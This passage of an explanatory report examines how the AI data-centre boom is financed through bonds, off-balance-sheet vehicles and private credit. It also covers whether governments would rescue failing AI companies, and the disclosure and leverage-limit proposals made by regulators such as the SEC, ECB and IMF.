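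Interest rates suggest that lenders don't expect the government to save the weaker companies. If investors had counted on a rescue, CoreWeave's bonds would not have yielded 15% in October, and Anthropic's unguaranteed notes would have paid less than 8.5%. The hyperscalers' low rates are harder to interpret, but the companies' profits are enough to explain them.

### Would a rescue be needed, or granted?

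John Williams, president of the New York Fed, told Reuters that he was not very worried about the borrowing because companies with high earnings were managing it. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, a research group in Washington, sees little evidence of financial fragility that would matter for the wider economy. Slok notes that the data centre boom is less than half the size of the US housing boom, which peaked at 6.6% of GDP in 2005, although data centres' share of GDP has been rising faster. Slok's employer arranges large loans to the AI industry, so he has some interest in a reassuring comparison.

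A technology company can also fail without its services stopping. A bank that loses its depositors' confidence may have to close within days, which is why governments rescue banks over a weekend. American bankruptcy law lets other companies keep operating while a court reduces their debts, and airlines have often kept flying while bankrupt. A bankrupt neocloud could keep renting out its chips while its lenders argued over who would own them. The case for a rescue would be stronger if a hyperscaler were in danger, because hospitals, banks and government agencies rely on its computers, but the hyperscalers are the borrowers least likely to fail.

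The US government has said that it wouldn't save an AI company. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that a government "backstop" could help to finance chips, then retracted the suggestion within hours. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, replied that there would be no federal bailout, because the country had at least five major AI developers and others would take a failed one's place. This is a good argument if one developer fails because of its own troubles, but a weaker one if demand for AI falls short and all five are in difficulty together. The government had also bought about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel three months earlier, so it was willing to put public money into a technology company it considered strategic.

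Inflation could make it harder for central banks to relieve financial stress. The New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics (2026), describes a scenario in which higher inflation brings down AI share prices and causes financial stress, but efforts to relieve the stress let inflation build. Schmid said in August that inflation was too high and that interest rates should rise. A central bank facing high inflation would be slow to cut rates to help data centre lenders.

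Help would most likely be aimed at credit markets in general. Since 2010 the law has barred the Federal Reserve from making emergency loans designed to save a single company, but it can still set up programmes open to many. In March 2020 it announced that it would buy corporate bonds, and credit spreads began to fall weeks before it had bought any. A similar programme in an AI slump would raise the price of hyperscalers' bonds along with other companies' bonds. Lenders can therefore hope for some protection even if they believe officials who rule out a bailout for AI.

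## What can regulators see, and what have they proposed?

Regulators can see most AI debt in pieces, but no public record connects a data centre to everyone who would lose money if it failed. Most proposals are therefore for better information. The IMF and the ECB also want limits on how much non-bank lenders borrow and on what they promise investors who may want their cash back. The European Union already limits borrowing by funds that make loans, but the limits are loose.

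### What companies and lenders have to report

Listed US companies must disclose guarantees, large leases that have not begun, and their maximum loss on vehicles they don't consolidate. Outsiders can add up some of these figures. The rating agency Moody's counted $969 billion of future data centre rent at the five hyperscalers at the end of 2025, according to Shaping Tomorrow's *Off the Books* (2026).

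In 2003, after Enron's collapse, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began requiring companies to list their debts, leases and purchase commitments in a single table, arranged by when they fell due. The SEC dropped this requirement in 2020 because much of the information was elsewhere in the accounts. Readers now have to collect it from separate notes, which companies don't all write in the same way.

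Lenders file reports of their own, and these differ in how much they show and who can read them:

| Record | Who can read it | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed company's accounts | Anyone | Debt, future leases, guarantees | Who lent to the vehicles |
| Prospectus for a public bond | Anyone | Terms and main risks | Often, which project the money pays for |
| Offering document for a private bond | Invited buyers | The project, its lease and any guarantee | Who owns the bond later |
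| US bank's reports | Anyone for totals, supervisors for large banks' individual loans | Lending to funds and other non-banks | What the funds do with the money |
| US life insurer's annual statement | Anyone | Each bond, by issuer | The tenant or guarantor behind the issuer |
| Private fund's report to the SEC | Regulators | The fund's size and borrowing | A full list of its loans |
| Business development company's accounts | Anyone | Each loan | Other lenders' claims on the borrower |

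The last row shows how *AI disruption in private credit* could quantify these companies' software loans. Chicago Booth points out that AI infrastructure financing is much harder to observe.

### Where one vehicle's debt disappears

Meta's accounts give its stake in the Hyperion campus, its rent and its maximum loss, but not the names of the lenders. Xu's *The Largest Investment Boom in History!* identifies the borrower as a vehicle called Beignet. Beignet sold its notes privately, so it doesn't have to publish accounts the way a listed company does.

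The notes appear in the records of some investors who bought them. American bond funds have to publish their holdings, and life insurers list each bond they own. But the issuer's name is Beignet, not Meta. An analyst who knows the connection can search for Beignet, while a saver whose fund holds both Beignet notes and Meta bonds probably wouldn't realise that both depend on Meta.

If a private credit fund buys the notes, they disappear from public view. Suppose a fund buys $500 million of notes with $300 million from its investors and a $200 million bank loan. The fund tells the SEC how much it has borrowed, and the bank reports a $200 million loan to a fund. Neither has to mention Hyperion. To find out what banks would lose if Meta left the campus, a supervisor would have to ask the bank, which would have to ask the fund.

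This gap could hide a lot of risk. Xu reports Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate that structures of this kind have issued about $1.4 trillion of debt, of which banks hold $700 billion to $800 billion. If so, banks still bear much of the risk that seems to have moved to private lenders, but nobody can confirm the estimate from published records. *Financing of historic AI buildout raises systemic risks in US* (Schneider, 2026) quotes Van Nieuwerburgh as calling the arrangements "freaking complicated" and comparing their opacity to that of subprime mortgages. Van Nieuwerburgh added that this did not mean financial distress was imminent.

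### Proposals for better information

Van Nieuwerburgh wants comparable disclosure of who owns each asset, who holds the debt, who has signed the lease and who has given a guarantee. With this information for every large data centre, a regulator could find all the projects that depend on Meta, for example, and see which banks, insurers and pension funds had lent to several of them. If the records also listed every loan secured on an asset, the regulator could see whether a borrower had pledged it more than once, as BIS economists fear.

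Better disclosure could also fill what Van Nieuwerburgh calls a "probability vacuum", which arises because accounting rules test lease renewals and guarantee payments separately. Suppose a tenant sees a 60% chance that it will renew and pay $12 billion in rent, and a 40% chance that it will leave and pay an average of $5 billion under the guarantee. Renewal isn't certain enough to record and a guarantee payment isn't likely enough, so the tenant records nothing, although it expects to pay $9.2 billion on average. A note giving that average would be more informative to lenders than the guarantee's maximum, though it would depend on the tenant's own estimate of the odds.

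The Financial Accounting Standards Board, the private body that writes US accounting rules, could go further and require companies to put more of these obligations on their balance sheets. That would probably take years. The board began work on its current lease rule in 2006, and listed companies started using it in 2019. The SEC could bring back its old table much sooner.

In Europe, part of the problem is that the data are split among authorities. A bank supervisor in one country and an insurance supervisor in another may each see only part of a fund's financing. In May the ECB called for better data collection, more sharing of existing data within the EU and more consistent definitions worldwide, according to FT Chinese. Cera, Dieckelmann and colleagues (2026) had to combine commercial, public and confidential data to estimate the euro area's exposure in *Stress in global private credit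 markets*, and their estimate can only be as complete as those sources. In November the ECB still described AI financing as opaque, partly because of circular deals.

In *The Fed doesn't know who's financing the $3 trillion AI boom*, the finance professor Joao Gomes (2026) makes a similar case for the United States. Gomes argues that the Federal Reserve has invested heavily since 2008 in understanding banks and mortgages and now needs comparable expertise in private markets. Gomes wants it to find out where the debt is and to model how losses would spread if revenue fell short or chips became obsolete early. Such a model would be of limited use without the data Van Nieuwerburgh asks for.

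The abstracts of the October bulletins by Eren and the Kansas City Fed describe risks but recommend no policy.

### Proposals to limit borrowing and withdrawals

In its October *Global Financial Stability Report*, the IMF went beyond disclosure and called on governments to limit leverage and liquidity mismatch in AI, private credit and other non-bank finance, according to *IMF Calls for Action Against Three Financial Stability Risks* (Geng and Liu, 2026). A fund has a liquidity mismatch if its investors can withdraw their money faster than it can sell its loans. The IMF wants early action because it thinks governments and central banks have limited room to soften a slump.

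A leverage limit lets a fund absorb larger losses before its bank forces it to sell. The private credit fund in the earlier example had $10 billion from investors and $5 billion from a bank, which let it borrow up to 35% of the value of its loans. If that value fell by about 5%, the fund would exceed the bank's limit. If a regulator had capped the fund's starting debt at 25% of its loans, their value could fall by about 29% before the bank's limit forced a sale. However, the fund could then lend only $13.3 billion instead of $15 billion.

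The EU's rules, which member states had to bring into national law by April 2026, are much looser than that. A fund that lends may hold assets worth up to 1.75 times its investors' money if investors can withdraw, and up to three times if they can't. The fund in the example holds assets worth 1.5 times its investors' money, so it would meet both limits and still have to sell after a 5% fall. The rules also apply mainly to European fund managers, while American funds presumably do most of the private lending to American data centres.

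The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators worldwide, has recommended leverage and liquidity restrictions for funds that allow withdrawals. The ECB has asked it to clarify whether these should apply to credit funds around the world, according to FT Chinese. A separate ECB report in May recommended new tools for liquidity stress and closer coordination across borders, according to MLex's *Non-bank finance risks highlight need for better data sharing* (2026). One existing tool is a notice period of, for example, 90 days, which gives a fund time to sell loans at a reasonable price before it has to return investors' cash.

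In November the ECB argued that the rules for non-banks need a "macroprudential lens", meaning that regulators should consider the whole market as well as each fund. For example, ten funds may each plan to raise cash by selling the same bonds, which looks sensible for each fund but can't work for all of them at once.

### Studies under way

The Bank of England is testing for this problem with an exercise, begun in December 2025, that asks banks and private market firms how they would respond to a severe global downturn. It planned to publish the final results in early 2027. The exercise could reveal conflicts between the firms' plans, which a list of loans would not show. But it covers private equity and private credit in general, and firms take part voluntarily.

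The Federal Reserve has a new task force on technologies such as AI, which Kevin Warsh said would study their pace, reach and economic impact, and what they mean for employment and inflation. Judge, in *Brian Judge homes in on the growing mismatch*, objects that the announcement did not mention financial stability. That criticism of the task force is fair, because a study of productivity won't show who holds data centre debt. Other parts of the Fed do follow the subject, as its November report shows. According to Treasury Today, Fed governor Lisa Cook has said that hidden exposures, rapid growth and untested lending arrangements make further credit problems more likely, and has promised to keep watching how such lending evolves.

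### Objections to tighter rules

Reporting costs money, and lenders have resisted it. US regulators adopted a more detailed version of the private fund report in 2024 but, after industry complaints, had postponed it three times by September 2025. A register of data centres should be cheaper to run. *After the AI Crash* (2026), a Vanderbilt University policy paper, counts over 3,000 US data centres planned or under construction. Their owners already know who has lent to them directly and who has signed the leases. Tracing later buyers of the notes would take more work.

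Regulators could also exempt small deals. The circular deals that Frost and colleagues studied made up nearly half of AI companies' investments in one another by value, but only 16.1% by number. They were therefore about four and a half times as large as the other deals on average, so a rule for large deals alone would cover much of the money. Companies may still object that rents and chip prices are trade secrets. Regulators could collect these figures confidentially, as they do with large banks' loans, and publish only who owes what to whom.

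A more serious worry is that regulation could prevent useful investment. Gomes warns against raising interest rates to restrain the AI boom, because higher rates could expose hidden leverage and stop projects that would have made the economy more productive. Nobody can measure that lost productivity, whereas inflation eventually appears in the data. This is a good argument against using interest rates, but it hardly applies to disclosure, which Gomes supports.

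It applies more to leverage limits. In the example above, the stricter limit reduces the fund's lending by 11%, and some of the lost loans would have funded good projects. Disclosure can also raise borrowing costs if lenders charge more once they see a borrower's other obligations, but in that case the old rate was too low for the risk.

Strict rules may also push loans towards less regulated lenders. After 2008, regulators made banks hold more capital against risky loans, and private funds took over part of that business. Wu reports that BIS officials already worry about AI funding passing through loosely regulated private credit. A limit on credit funds in one country could move the loans to insurers or to funds in other countries.

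Disclosure rules can avoid this problem if they apply to the data centre's owner, who would have to name the lender wherever it was based. Leverage limits are harder to protect from it without an international agreement. Regulators can still limit how much banks lend to the funds, which would also restrain foreign funds that borrow from those banks.

Central banks have little direct power over non-banks. In the US, the SEC oversees fund managers and the states supervise insurers, so the Federal Reserve can't order an ordinary private credit fund to list its loans. But the Treasury's Office of Financial Research has been able to demand data from financial companies since 2010, by subpoena if necessary. The Fed can also press the banks it supervises to find out what a fund owns before lending to it.

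Judge expects the Fed to come under enormous pressure to support non-bank lenders and data centre debt if short-term funding dries up. The Fed would then have to decide within days whether a fund was short of cash or insolvent, which would be very difficult if it had never seen the fund's loans.
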